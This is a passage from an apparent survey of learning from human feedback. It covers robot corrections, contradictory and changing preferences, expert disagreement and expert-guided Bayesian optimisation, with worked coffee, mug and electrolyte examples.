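which is the preference perceptron's update with an adjustable step size η. The robot then replans the rest of the task at once. Because it has learned a weight and not just a new path, a push away from one obstacle also keeps it farther from the next. It always follows its current best estimate, however, and never tries a path just to learn from the person's reaction.

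In a user study, people taught a seven-joint robot arm to keep a cup upright, move closer to a table and avoid a laptop. On all three tasks, they spent significantly less time and effort pushing the learning robot than one that returned to its plan. The researchers chose the desired behaviour and showed it to participants beforehand, so the study measured how easily people could teach a known preference, not how well they could express their own.

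It is difficult to push a mug down without tilting it, and an accidental tilt can change the wrong weight, as in the mug example. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) addressed this by assuming that each push is meant to change only one feature. The robot updates only the weight of the feature that the push changed most. The expert's push changed closeness by 0.4 and uprightness by 0.2, so the weights become 0.6 for closeness and 1 for uprightness. The low path now scores 1.10 and the very low path 1.08, so the robot chooses the path she really likes best.

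The rule can also fail. If the push had tilted the mug more than it lowered it, the robot would have changed only the weight for uprightness, which she did not mean to change. The result also depends on how the designer scales the features, because a change of 0.4 on one scale is not necessarily bigger than a change of 0.2 on another. An expert who wants to change two features has to push again.

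### Advice about direction

Some corrections don't include a new path. In COACH (Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans), which Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar proposed in 2015, the expert watches the system act and occasionally indicates that an action should have been larger or smaller. Another method with the same acronym treats feedback as a score for an action.

*Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019) describes the basic algorithm. For each part of an action, such as steering or speed, the expert's advice h is +1 to increase it, −1 to decrease it and 0 for no correction. The program multiplies h by a fixed amount e, because the expert does not say how large the change should be.

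The program also predicts what advice the expert will give in each situation and takes larger steps when the prediction is strong. In *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (2019), the step size is proportional to |H| + c, where H is the predicted advice and c is a small constant. Suppose H starts at zero and moves halfway towards each new piece of advice, with "more" counted as 1 and "less" as −1. After the expert says "more" twice in the same situation, H is 0.75. If the expert then says "less", H falls to −0.125 and the steps become much smaller. This makes sense because repeated advice in one direction suggests that the action is still far from right, while a reversal suggests that it has just gone past the right value.

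The original version of COACH trains each part of an action separately, so advice about speed does not alter the steering. This avoids the accidental changes that come with a physical push. *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) extended COACH to neural networks and suggested linking the parts of an action when the expert knows they are related.

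*From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) criticises methods based on COACH for treating the adjusted action as the best one. With the mug, "lower" turns a height of 50 cm into a training target of 45 cm, though the expert never chose 45 cm. If the program stores this example and trains on it again after the robot has learned to carry the mug at 10 cm, the robot will learn to carry it higher again. COACH also changes the policy directly without estimating a utility function, so it learns no weight for closeness that could be applied to a different table.

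### The moment of intervention

When an expert interrupts a robot to correct it, the timing is also informative, because she let the robot continue until then. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used both the correction and its timing in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*. Their data were 876 corrections from an earlier experiment in which 120 people supervised a robot arm picking up and placing objects.

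One method turns each correction into comparisons and fits a utility function to them with the probit response model. In comparisons based on what the person changed, her path counts as better than the rest of the robot's plan. One version compares the average utility of the two paths, and another compares them at 30 matching points.

Comparisons based on timing are between moments in the robot's behaviour before the expert stepped in. One version assumes the behaviour got steadily worse, so each moment was better than the next. Another assumes it improved up to some peak and then deteriorated. Nobody records when this peak occurred, so the program has to estimate it along with the utility function.

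Wang and Fitzgerald could not observe anyone's true utility function, so they tested the estimates on two other tasks. In goal inference, the program inferred where the robot was supposed to go. The score measures how far its probabilities were from a target centred on the true goal, and zero is perfect. In correction forecasting, the program predicted how many seconds remained before the person would intervene. The table gives average results from the tests they used to choose the models' settings.

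| Source of the comparisons | Goal inference score | Forecasting error |
|---|---|---|
| Correction against plan, whole paths | 0.70 | 1.12 s |
| Correction against plan, 30 matching points | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
| Steady decline before the intervention | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| Rise to a peak, then decline | 0.24 | 1.11 s |

With neural networks as utility functions, corrections revealed the most about the goal, and timing was the most useful for predicting interventions. With a weighted sum of features instead, the goal inference score for matching points rose from 0.07 to 1.57. This is a reason for caution about the many correction methods that rely on weighted sums.

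Wang and Fitzgerald also combined matching points with steady decline by learning a separate utility function from each. In the final comparison, the combination had the best average score for goal inference and came second to steady decline in forecasting. They concluded that the two sources complement each other. But the combination was not significantly better than steady decline alone on either task, so the evidence that a system needs both is weaker than their conclusion suggests.

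The models worked about as well on people whose corrections they had not seen in training, which is encouraging for a system that has to serve new users. But the program learned from examples labelled with the true goal. The forecasting test also included only runs that somebody had interrupted, so it measured how well the program could predict when a person would step in, but not whether they would. The study did not use the learned utilities to control a robot, so it is still unknown whether they would reduce the number of corrections people have to make.

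### What the expert contributes and what it costs her

The preference perceptron treats a correction as a comparison between the proposal and an improved version, except that the expert creates the improved version instead of choosing it from a set of candidates. Jain and colleagues pointed out that corrections help when a robot's best proposals are all bad but already in the right order, because the robot then learns nothing from re-ranking.

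The extra skill needed to make a correction depends on the interface. Both people who trained the PR2 already knew its simulator, and users found it harder to correct a path in the simulator than to move Baxter's arm directly. A correction can also be too much trouble for a small improvement. If the expert lets a mediocre path pass, the preference perceptron learns nothing, and a system that interprets silence as approval wrongly treats the path as good.

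The system may also lack the feature she wants to change. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues studied this problem for physical corrections in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018). Suppose she pushes the arm aside because it blocks her light, but the robot's only features are closeness and uprightness. It will attribute the push to one or both of them and learn a preference she does not have. Tracking uncertainty over its hypotheses does not solve the problem, because the system still assumes that one of them is right. Wang and Fitzgerald described later work by Bobu and colleagues that estimates how well the robot's model can explain a correction, so that the robot need not trust an explanation that fits badly.

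Editing text has the same difficulties, but users have more reason to make the effort because they often need the finished text anyway. Shivaswamy and Joachims gave the example of a person who corrects a machine translation. Her version is probably better than the original, but she may have stopped editing as soon as it was good enough.

A user's edits to a language model's draft don't always express lasting preferences. Suppose a user cuts an email from 200 words to 120, removes a joke and corrects a colleague's name. She may want all her emails to be shorter, or only this one because the colleague is busy. The joke may have been wrong for this colleague but welcome to a friend, and the name correction fixes a fact about one person rather than the style. A system that treats the edited email as the best possible text will imitate all these changes together. To learn which changes reflect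 lasting preferences, it needs to see edits to other emails or ask the user.

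## When judgements contradict one another or change

A user may shorten one email and lengthen the next because the two emails need different lengths, because she has changed her mind, or by mistake. Most of the methods described so far assume one fixed utility function, so they would treat at least one of her edits as an error. Asking the same questions again can help separate mistakes from the other causes.

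| Cause of the contradiction | What the system sees if it asks again |
|---|---|
| Random mistake | The better option wins most of the repeats |
| Cycle | The same cycle comes back |
| Changed aim | The expert keeps giving her newer answer |
| Context | Her answer depends on the situation |
| Options she cannot compare | Her answer varies, even after a small improvement to one option |
| Disagreement between experts | Each expert repeats her own answer |

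### A cycle among three experts

Suppose three experts taste blends A, B and C. The first ranks them ABC, the second BCA and the third CAB. A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C by two to one, and C beats A by two to one. Each expert's ranking is consistent, but no single ranking of the blends agrees with all three majority votes.

A Bradley-Terry model gives each blend a score, chosen so that the blend's predicted number of wins matches its actual number. Here each blend wins three of its six votes, so the model scores all three equally. It predicts an even split for every pair, although two thirds of the experts prefer one blend in each pair. If the experts had tossed coins instead, the blends would get the same scores on average. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this limitation as a decisive disadvantage of models that derive comparisons from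 scores.

One taster can produce the same cycle if she picks whichever blend is better on two of three qualities, such as aroma, body and sweetness, and the rankings on those qualities match the three experts' rankings. Researchers have long disagreed about how often people do this. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) cites a 1954 paper for the view that we can't assume human preferences are free of cycles. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) left the question open for individuals but pointed out that a group's preferences can form a cycle even if no member's do.

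A single cycle in the answers is weak evidence that an expert's preferences are cyclic. An expert with a clear ranking who errs on 10% of comparisons will produce a cycle in 9% of triples, and one who guesses every time will do so in 25%. If the system repeats all three questions, the first expert has only about a 7% chance of giving the same cycle again, so a repeated cycle is much stronger evidence.

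### Four kinds of winner

If no utility function fits the judgements, the system needs another definition of the best option. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) discusses three existing definitions and proposes a fourth, the von Neumann winner.

| Winner | Definition | Result for A, B and C | Result with a copy of A added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet | Beats every other option | None | None |
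| Copeland | Wins the most head-to-head contests | Three-way tie | C |
| Borda | Has the best average chance against a random rival | Three-way tie | C |
| Von Neumann | A lottery with at least an even chance against every option | One third each | One third for B, one third for C, and one third shared by A and its copy |

The lottery picks a blend at random each time. Against A, its chance of winning is 1/2 when it picks A, 1/3 when it picks B and 2/3 when it picks C, which averages 1/2. The same holds against B and C. Dudík and colleagues treated the choice as a game between two players, each trying to pick an option that beats the other's, and showed that such a lottery always exists.

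The last column of the table shows a weakness of the Copeland and Borda winners. Adding a copy of A doesn't change which coffees are available, but C beats both versions of A and so gains an extra win. A Bradley-Terry model would also rank C first if the experts compared every pair equally often. This sensitivity to copies is a serious problem when the options are programs, because a large set may contain many that behave identically.

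When the answers follow a logistic or probit model with a single utility function, the option with the highest utility wins under all four definitions. Otherwise the choice of definition can matter a lot. *Sparse Dueling Bandits* (2015) gives an example in which one option beats every other with probability 0.51, and a second narrowly loses to the first but always beats the rest. The first is the Condorcet winner, but most people would probably choose the second. With ten options, the second beats a random rival with probability 0.94, compared with 0.51 for the first.

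Such disagreements occur in practice. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015) reports that, on data about search rankings, Copeland and von Neumann winners overlapped in 99.94% of cases, but Copeland and Borda winners overlapped in only 51.49%. The method of González and colleagues recommends the candidate with the best average chance of beating a random opponent, so it uses the Borda definition whenever a single utility function does not fit.

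### Learning without a utility function

Many duelling bandit algorithms assume that a Condorcet winner exists and rule out an option once another has clearly beaten it. In a cycle, this would rule out all three blends. *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem* (2016) warns that such an algorithm can fail to find a Copeland winner when there is no Condorcet winner. The usual definition of regret also requires a Condorcet winner, because it compares the options shown with one that beats every other option. Dudík and colleagues instead compared the options shown with the fixed policy that would have done best against them over the whole session.

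One algorithm by Dudík and colleagues runs two copies of a learning program against each other. Each copy proposes an option, and the expert's answer rewards one copy and penalises the other. Each learns to propose options that beat those the other usually proposes, and over many rounds their average choices approach a von Neumann winner. The algorithm's time and memory use grow in proportion to the number of policies, so Dudík and colleagues also developed two methods that scale better by using an ordinary classification program.

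Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to language models. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces it back to work on duelling bandits. Munos and colleagues first trained a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts the probability that a person prefers the first. Because it doesn't score each response separately, it can represent a cycle. They then looked for the policy

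π* = arg max over π of the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′),

which is the policy whose worst result against any rival is as good as possible. This is a von Neumann winner, or in the language of game theory a Nash equilibrium.

To find the solution, the model writes one response and a rival model writes another. The preference model estimates the chance that the first would be preferred, and training makes the model more likely to write responses for which that chance is high. If the rival were simply the current model, training could cycle from A to C to B and back to A. Munos and colleagues' main algorithm therefore uses a mixture of the current model and the original one as the rival, and a penalty keeps the trained model close to the original. They proved that, for a simplified version, the distance from the solution shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of training steps.

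They argued that this gives more stable results than a reward model when people disagree. Suppose that 34 of 100 tasters rank the blends ABC, 33 BCA and 33 CAB. A Bradley-Terry model gives A a slightly higher score than B or C, so a system that maximises the score always serves A. If one taster switches from ABC to BCA, the system always serves B instead. The same switch changes the von Neumann lottery only from 34% A, 32% B and 34% C to 34% A, 34% B and 32% C.

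In a test on summarising text, the best Nash version beat a conventionally trained model 59.8% of the time, as judged by another language model. Munos and colleagues said the comparison was not meant to show which approach was better. Others have since extended the approach, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies it to diffusion models, which are widely used to generate images.

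Giving up the utility function has several drawbacks. A win rate counts a slight preference as much as a strong one, so the lottery may include a blend that one expert can't stand. The system also has more to learn, since 100 candidates have 99 independent differences in utility but 4,950 pairs. A robot loses the rewards for individual states that Programming by Feedback used to search for programs. And although a chatbot can give different answers on different days, few people would want a hearing aid that picks its settings at random.

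### When the answer depends on the situation

The cycle between the three experts disappears if the system knows who is drinking, because it can then serve each of them her favourite. Other contradictions also disappear once the system accounts for context. For example, an expert may want a robot to keep away from the stove on Monday but not on Tuesday, when the stove is off. These two answers conflict if the utility function includes the robot's distance from the stove but not the stove's temperature.

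Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, argued that in such cases the expert values safety as much as before, and only the importance of the distance has changed. Their system first asks her to compare two situations on one feature at a time, such as how well the robot respects the distance from the stove. If the stove is off in both, she can answer that they are equivalent. The system uses these answers to adjust the feature so that distance stops counting when the stove is cold, then learns the weights from ordinary comparisons.

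In simulations, this method needed a tenth as many ordinary comparisons as competing methods to reach the same accuracy. All the methods also had 100 preliminary answers, or 300 when context affected three features, which is a lot to ask of one person. In a separate study, 12 people each gave 100 answers for each of two features. Their ratings of the result levelled off between 50 and 100 answers, so fewer answers might be enough.

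The participants also differed on how a utensil's sharpness should affect the robot's distance from a person. Six shared a general pattern, and the other six had five different ones. A model based on the most common pattern would have been wrong for half the group.

How a system asks a question is also part of the context. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that people choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" than when it is described as having a "10% mortality rate", and that they sometimes choose one option but rate another higher. People often work out a preference only when asked for it, using whatever they notice at the time. A system can vary the order and wording of its questions so that no single presentation influences every answer, though this makes the answers less consistent.

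### Preferences that change

Someone new to coffee may prefer mild blends at first and come to like bitter ones after a dozen cups. Her early answers were accurate when she gave them, but they now lead the system to the wrong blends. The system also influenced the change, since she might never have acquired the taste if it had offered her only mild blends.

Several recent studies have asked people to judge the same things twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses to their own questions, then compared them again three days later. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. If their preferences had not changed and their errors were independent, this would imply an error rate of 20%. The true rate may be lower, because a second answer of "about the same" also counted as a change.

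In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) asked experts to score business proposals again after about three months. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one point. They interpreted this as experts revising their judgements, but random error could explain the changes equally well, because the scores moved in both directions. The paper does not give the number of scores, and the percentages could come from as few as eight. A one-point change also might not alter which of two proposals an expert prefers.

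Consistency also depends on the question. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), two annotators rated descriptions of films for blind viewers, one in Italian and one in German. Their agreement with their own earlier ratings, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect), was 0.72 and 0.80 on overall quality but only 0.04 on whether a description left a gap in the context.

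A system can follow a changing preference by giving old answers less weight. Suppose it multiplies the weight of every earlier answer by 0.9 after each round. If a taster has given twenty answers favouring mild blends, six favouring bitter ones will outweigh them, compared with 21 if every answer counts equally. But the system never has more than ten answers' worth of evidence, however long the session lasts. If her taste has not changed, it discards useful information and keeps reacting to random mistakes.

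Giving each answer its own error level, as the ridge noise model does, limits the damage from isolated mistakes, but it makes the system slow to follow a real change in the expert's judgement, because the change at first looks like a run of mistakes. The error level can also depend on how strong the expert says her preference is. In the chatbot study, people repeated 74% of their strong preferences and 59% of their slight ones. Under the same assumptions as before, a strong preference should multiply the odds by about 5.5 and a slight one by about 2.4. But a gap this large could easily arise by chance in 75 comparisons, and people differ in what they mean by "much better".

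The researchers in that study trained their model only on strong preferences, which left 291 of the 821 judgements. The model predicted 72.8% of these correctly, but that figure does not show how well it would predict closer choices.

Repeating old questions is the most direct way to detect a change, but each repeat takes the place of a question about a new candidate. Five repeats would use a sixth of a 30-answer session. Repeats are also hard to interpret, because with a 20% error rate there is an 85% chance that at least one of the five answers will differ from the original even if her preferences are stable. The system should look for several changes in the same direction, such as from mild to bitter. It gains most by repeating the comparisons on which its current recommendation depends.

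### Indifference and "I don't know"

An expert who calls two blends equally good has compared them, so her answer is evidence that the preference margin is close to zero. The answer "I don't know" gives no evidence about the margin, because the expert may not have seen the important moment in a clip, or may be unable to weigh one difference against another, such as a drug's effectiveness against its side effects.

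An expert who is forced to choose has to guess both when she is indifferent and when she can't tell which option is better. Suppose a robot drops a cup in one of two runs, which makes the other run better by a margin of 3, but the expert did not see the cup fall. She will pick the worse run half the time. A logistic model with β = 1 predicts this mistake only 5% of the time, so one wrong guess shifts the odds between margins of 3 and −3 by a factor of 20 in the wrong direction. If she is indifferent, her guess makes the system infer a preference she doesn't have. After many repeats, both experts' answers would split evenly and the model would estimate that the options are equally good, which is right for the indifferent expert and wrong for the one who missed the fall.

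To avoid this, Dewancker and colleagues allowed the answer "equivalent" and added a tie parameter to the Bradley-Terry model. In the standard version of such a model, with margin z and a tie parameter θ of at least 1,

P(she prefers a) = 1 / (1 + θe^(−z)) and P(she prefers b) = 1 / (1 + θe^z),

and the remaining probability is for a tie. With θ = 2, a tie has a probability of 33% at a margin of 0, 27% at 1 and 7% at 3. A tie is therefore strong evidence against a large margin but can hardly distinguish 0 from 1.

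Duelling bandits can also use ties. *Identifying Copeland Winners in Dueling Bandits with Indifferences* (2023) in effect counts indifference as half a win. An answer of "I don't know" should instead leave the estimates unchanged and prompt a different question.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues found that ties were essential for working out when a feature stops mattering. But once their system moved on to learning the weights, it did better if it discarded ties and asked another question.

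The system can tell indifference from an inability to compare by slightly improving one option and asking again. If the expert is indifferent between two treatments, making one a little cheaper should lead her to prefer it. If she still can't choose, she probably can't weigh effectiveness against side effects, and the system should keep both treatments instead of assuming she values them equally.

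Undecided answers are common. In the chatbot study, "about the same" made up 148 of the 821 judgements, or 18%. Ghafouri and colleagues cited survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option dramatically changed the distribution of answers. They also cited a 1964 study in which many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political questions months apart.

To see how much inconsistent answers matter, Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from existing data. For 18.6% of prompts, this reversed the majority's verdict on whether the content was harmful. The verdicts therefore depend heavily on which annotators researchers include, but the new ones are not necessarily better, since someone with a complicated view may also answer inconsistently.

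### How often experts agree with one another

Experts may disagree because they apply stable standards that differ from one another. Ratings of how similar two texts were in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) suggest this. When people rated a pair again after a long delay, with the texts in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one on a five-point scale, though this is a lenient test. Agreement between people on overall similarity was only 0.373 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. If random errors were the only cause of disagreement, people would agree with one another about as often as with themselves.

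*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) contains the largest recent measurement of expert agreement on pairwise comparisons. Three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Agreement was higher for law than for the arts.

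A model could predict these judgements more accurately than the 71.4% that the paper treats as a practical upper limit. A model that always gave the majority answer would match all three experts on unanimous pairs and two of the three on nearly all the others, or about 86% of individual answers.

Experts can disagree about matters of fact as well as taste. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), experts judged whether answers to medical questions contained particular claims. Their agreement ranged from an alpha of 0.75 for sepsis to 0.20 for immunology, although the immunology figure covers only 16 claims.

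Written rules can help. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), two experts who used written standards to classify sources by type reached an alpha of 0.83, even though neither had helped to write the standards. Written rules work well when somebody can state the rule in advance, but interactive optimisation is mainly for tasks where nobody can. Rules also leave room for interpretation. Ghafouri and colleagues gave the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each will answer consistently, so repeating the questions won't reveal the misunderstanding.

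### Whether an average represents anyone

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health problems. The psychiatrists used the same detailed scales and trained together for 90 minutes, but differences between the responses accounted for only about 27% of the variation in their scores. The rest came from differences between the psychiatrists and from error. The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses involving suicide or hallucinations than about those involving ADHD.

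The psychiatrists' scores differed most on how clearly a response stated the limits of AI. Of the 170 responses that one psychiatrist scored 4 out of 5, another scored 163 as 2. In interviews, the stricter one said she gave high scores only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The other was satisfied if it suggested professional help and did not claim to offer therapy. They were applying different standards, so their average score of 3 should not be read as a mediocre rating on a shared one.

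These figures exaggerate the problem for systems that use comparisons. If one psychiatrist always scored two points lower than another, their measured agreement would be poor, but they would prefer the same response in every pair. On this question the stricter psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a score of 2, so it is hard to tell from her scores which she would have preferred. With only three psychiatrists, the study is also too small to show how common each view is in the profession. The interviews are better evidence of a real conflict than the agreement figures, because in them the psychiatrists expressed different ideas of what a good response should do.

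Averaging makes sense when experts want the same thing and make independent errors. When they want different things, the result depends on what the system averages. Suppose one taster likes a blend with 10% robusta and another likes one with 50%. Each values her own favourite at 10 and the other's at 0, and both value a 30% blend at 4. Averaging the recipes gives the 30% blend, which has the lowest average utility of the three. Averaging the utilities gives each favourite a score of 5, so the system chooses one of them even though the other taster values it at 0. If both valued the 30% blend at 6, it would be a good compromise.

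Even this calculation assumes that 10 points mean the same to both tasters, which comparisons alone can't establish. Jafari et al. and Lin et al. recommended keeping experts' views separate instead of merging them into one score. A system can do this by learning a utility function for each expert and showing where their recommendations differ. For a shared coffee machine, someone then has to decide how much each person's taste should count.

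## Combining an expert's judgement with measurements

Tasters who share a coffee machine decide for themselves which blend is best, but a chemist who expects one battery electrolyte to conduct better than another has to test them to find out whether she is right. Her opinion is still useful because tests are slow and expensive. Yu and colleagues estimate that a typical round of experiments on a new material takes days to weeks of work and costs hundreds to thousands of dollars.

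The expert is now an adviser, and measurements can show that she is wrong. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation learns from measurements alone, but it has very few at first, which is when her knowledge seems to help most. *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems* (2024) discusses a 2023 study of computer chip manufacturing in which experts sped up the early search, but the algorithm was more efficient on its own later. One suggested reason is that experts often change only one or two variables at a time.

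### What good and bad advice is worth

Suppose a laboratory has twelve electrolytes to test, only one of which is good, and each test takes a day. If it tests them in random order, it needs 6.5 tests on average to find the good one. An expert believes the good one is among four particular electrolytes, so the laboratory tests those first. If she is right, it needs 2.5 tests on average. If she is wrong, it needs 8.5, because it wastes four tests and then needs another 4.5 on average to search the remaining eight.

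The expert's advice saves four days if she is right and adds two if she is wrong. Following it saves time on average if she is right more than one time in three, which is how often she would be right if she picked four electrolytes at random.

Tests can be wrong, so one failure does not rule an electrolyte out. Suppose a test misses the good electrolyte 20% of the time, and the system always tests the most probable one. If the expert is 60% sure of her group, each of her four electrolytes starts at 15% and each of the other eight at 5%. A failed test cuts an electrolyte's weight to a fifth, from 15 to 3, which is below the 5 of those outside her group. The system therefore leaves her group after four failures, one for each of her electrolytes.

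If she is 90% sure, her four electrolytes start at 22.5% each and the others at 1.25%. One failure lowers the weight of one of her four to 4.5, which is still higher than the others, so the system tests all four again before trying the others. If her hunch is wrong, her extra confidence therefore leads to eight wasted tests instead of four. If she is 100% sure, the others start at zero and the system never tests them.

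### Four ways to use advice

| Advice | What the expert does | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | Marks promising regions before the search | The acquisition scores or the surrogate model |
| Comparison | Predicts which of two untested candidates is better | The surrogate model, or a separate model of her beliefs |
| Choice | Picks one of several proposed experiments | The next experiment |
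| Veto | Accepts or rejects a proposed experiment | Whether the system runs it or proposes another |

Some methods combine an expert's judgement with measurements. In *Human-AI Collaborative Bayesian Optimisation*, the expert can change a proposed experiment or mark good and bad regions as results come in. In *Expert-guided Bayesian Optimisation for Human-in-the-loop Experimental Design of Known Systems* (Savage and del Rio Chanona, 2023), the algorithm proposes several alternatives for the expert to choose from. This design is based on the hypothesis that people are better at choosing among a few options than at setting a continuous value.

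*BO-Muse* (2023) runs experiments in pairs, one chosen by the expert and one by the algorithm. The paper shows that the search converges whatever the expert picks. But if the expert's experiments give the algorithm no useful information, half the experiments are wasted.

### Priors that fade

πBO, which Hvarfner and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a simple way to use a prior. As Adachi, Planden and colleagues (2023), in *Looping in the Human*, explained, the expert supplies π(x), her probability that candidate x is the best. In round t, the system tests the candidate with the highest value of

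α(x) × π(x)^(γ/t),

where α is the ordinary acquisition function and γ controls how long her advice lasts. Suppose she thinks one candidate is ten times as likely as another to be the best. With γ = 2, her advice multiplies its relative score by 100 in the first round, 10 in the second and 1.6 in the tenth. The advice fades on this schedule whether it has turned out well or badly.

ColaBO, from *A General Framework for User-Guided Bayesian Optimization* (2023), builds the expert's belief into the surrogate model. The system draws many functions that fit the measurements so far and gives more weight to those that agree with her belief. Suppose she believes that the best temperature is between 60 and 80 degrees, and 200 of 1,000 functions peak in that range. If each of these gets nine times the weight of the others, together they make up 69% of the total weight. If later measurements leave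 only 20 in 1,000 with a peak there, their share falls to 16%. The ninefold weighting does not change over time, so her advice loses influence here because the measurements contradict it.

ColaBO sped up the search substantially when the expert's prior was accurate. However, it relies on many random samples, and the computation needed to sample from her prior grows exponentially with the number of variables in it. It also lets her give advice only once, at the start.

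### CoExBO

Chemists can often say which of two electrolytes looks more promising, even though few can state a probability for every possible one. Adachi and colleagues used such comparisons in CoExBO (Collaborative and Explainable Bayesian Optimization). The expert first compares random pairs of untested candidates. The system then uses the answers to estimate, as González and colleagues did, the average chance that the expert would prefer each candidate to a randomly chosen alternative.

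The system then proposes two candidates in every round. The first has the highest upper confidence bound, μ + √β s, where μ is the estimated result, s is its standard deviation and β controls how much the system explores. The second has the highest bound after the system combines its estimates with the expert's. She picks one, the laboratory tests it, and the system updates its models of the objective and of her beliefs.

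In the blended estimate, her opinion has the weight

w = s² / (s² + v + γt²s²),

where v is the system's uncertainty about what she believes. If her answers are few or inconsistent, v is large and her opinion counts for little. However consistent she is, w cannot exceed 1/(1 + γt²). With γ = 0.1, this limit falls from 91% in the first round to 29% in the fifth and 9% in the tenth.

Before the expert chooses a candidate, the system shows her its predictions, its uncertainty and the features that most affected each candidate's score. This may increase her trust, but it also makes her choice harder to interpret. In an example by Adachi and colleagues, the expert picks a candidate because it lies in a more uncertain region. The system then treats her choice as evidence that she expects a better result there, although she was only responding to the uncertainty it had shown her.

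Adachi and colleagues tested CoExBO with human experts on the design of lithium-ion batteries. They reported that the experts and the algorithm together worked significantly faster than eight other methods.

### A veto with two checks

In *Principled Bayesian Optimisation in Collaboration with Human Experts*, Xu, Adachi and colleagues (2024) asked the expert only to accept or reject proposed experiments. Their algorithm, COBOL, learns to predict her answers. In each round it finds an ordinary candidate and an advised one. It chooses the advised one in the same way, but penalises candidates she would probably reject.

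The advised candidate must pass two checks. First, it must still have a chance of being the best. If the system's estimates show with high confidence that some electrolyte scores at least 70, and the advised one can plausibly score no more than 65, the advised one fails. Second, its result must be uncertain enough to be worth measuring, with a standard deviation at least 1/η of the ordinary candidate's. With η = 3, an advised candidate needs a standard deviation of at least 2 if the ordinary one has 6.

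If the advised candidate fails either check, the laboratory tests the ordinary one. If it passes both, the expert accepts or rejects it, unless the system can already predict her answer well enough. When she rejects a candidate, the system looks for another without running an experiment. Xu and colleagues proved that, with the usual Gaussian process models, the share of rounds in which she has to answer falls towards zero, a result they called a handover guarantee.

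This saves her time, but the laboratory may test an ordinary candidate that she would have vetoed. That is reasonable if she rejects candidates only because she expects poor results. However, *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) notes that experts also supply knowledge about safety and regulation that is hard to write into an objective. A good measurement does not show that an objection on those grounds was wrong. If an experiment could be dangerous, the designer should exclude it from the search.

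### What a no-harm guarantee promises

Xu and colleagues also proved a no-harm guarantee for total regret, counted in the measured objective and only over the candidates tested. With high probability, this regret stays below a limit that grows no faster with the number of experiments than the limit for ordinary Bayesian optimisation. This holds whatever the expert believes, even if she is trying to mislead the system.

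Bad advice can still lead to extra experiments. Xu and colleagues reported that it can raise the limit by a factor of (2 + η)/4, which is 1.25 for η = 3 and 3 for η = 10. A larger η lets the system follow good advice more closely but also lets bad advice do more harm. In the example with twelve electrolytes, wrong advice raised the average from 6.5 tests to 8.5, and a no-harm guarantee allows such increases. The guarantee also compares only the limits for the two methods, so in any particular laboratory the ordinary search may do much better than its limit and easily outperform the advised one.

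The proof assumes that the candidates lie in a bounded region, that measurement errors are independent and rarely large, and that the objective is smooth in the way the Gaussian process requires. It also assumes that the expert's beliefs are smooth in a similar way and that her answers follow a logistic model. If the designer misjudges how sharply the objective varies, both the advised search and the ordinary one lose their guarantees.

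CoExBO's guarantee is weaker and rests on the limit on w, which makes the two proposals increasingly alike over the rounds. Adachi and colleagues also stated that, in a given round, a good belief makes the advised candidate's regret smaller than the ordinary candidate's. Read literally, this cannot always be true, because the ordinary candidate may be the best one and have no regret. The theorem makes more sense as a comparison of how large each regret could be.

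### Comparisons as cheap measurements

CoExBO keeps the expert's beliefs in a separate model. *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization* (Haltia, Hyvönen and Kaski, 2026) uses a single model for both the expert's beliefs and the measurements. It uses the probit response model to treat the expert's answer about two untested candidates as a noisy measurement of which has the higher objective value. Before each step, the system calculates how much another comparison or another measurement is expected to improve its final recommendation, and divides each gain by its cost. If a comparison costs 1 and should gain 0.02, while a measurement costs 5 and should gain 0.08, the system asks the expert, because the comparison should gain 0.02 per unit of cost and the measurement only 0.016.

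Haltia and colleagues tested this on four mathematical functions. A program compared candidates by their true values plus random noise. The budget of 150 allowed either 30 measurements or 150 comparisons. The table shows the average value of the final recommendation over 50 runs, where 1 is the best possible.

| Method | Branin (2 inputs) | Hartmann (6 inputs) | Branin-Currin (2 inputs) | VLMOP2 (2 inputs) |
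|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sources | 0.988 | 0.984 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Measurements only | 0.988 | 0.929 | 0.853 | 0.998 |
| Comparisons only | 0.921 | 0.874 | 0.912 | 0.955 |
| CoExBO | 0.767 | 0.813 | 0.514 | 0.836 |

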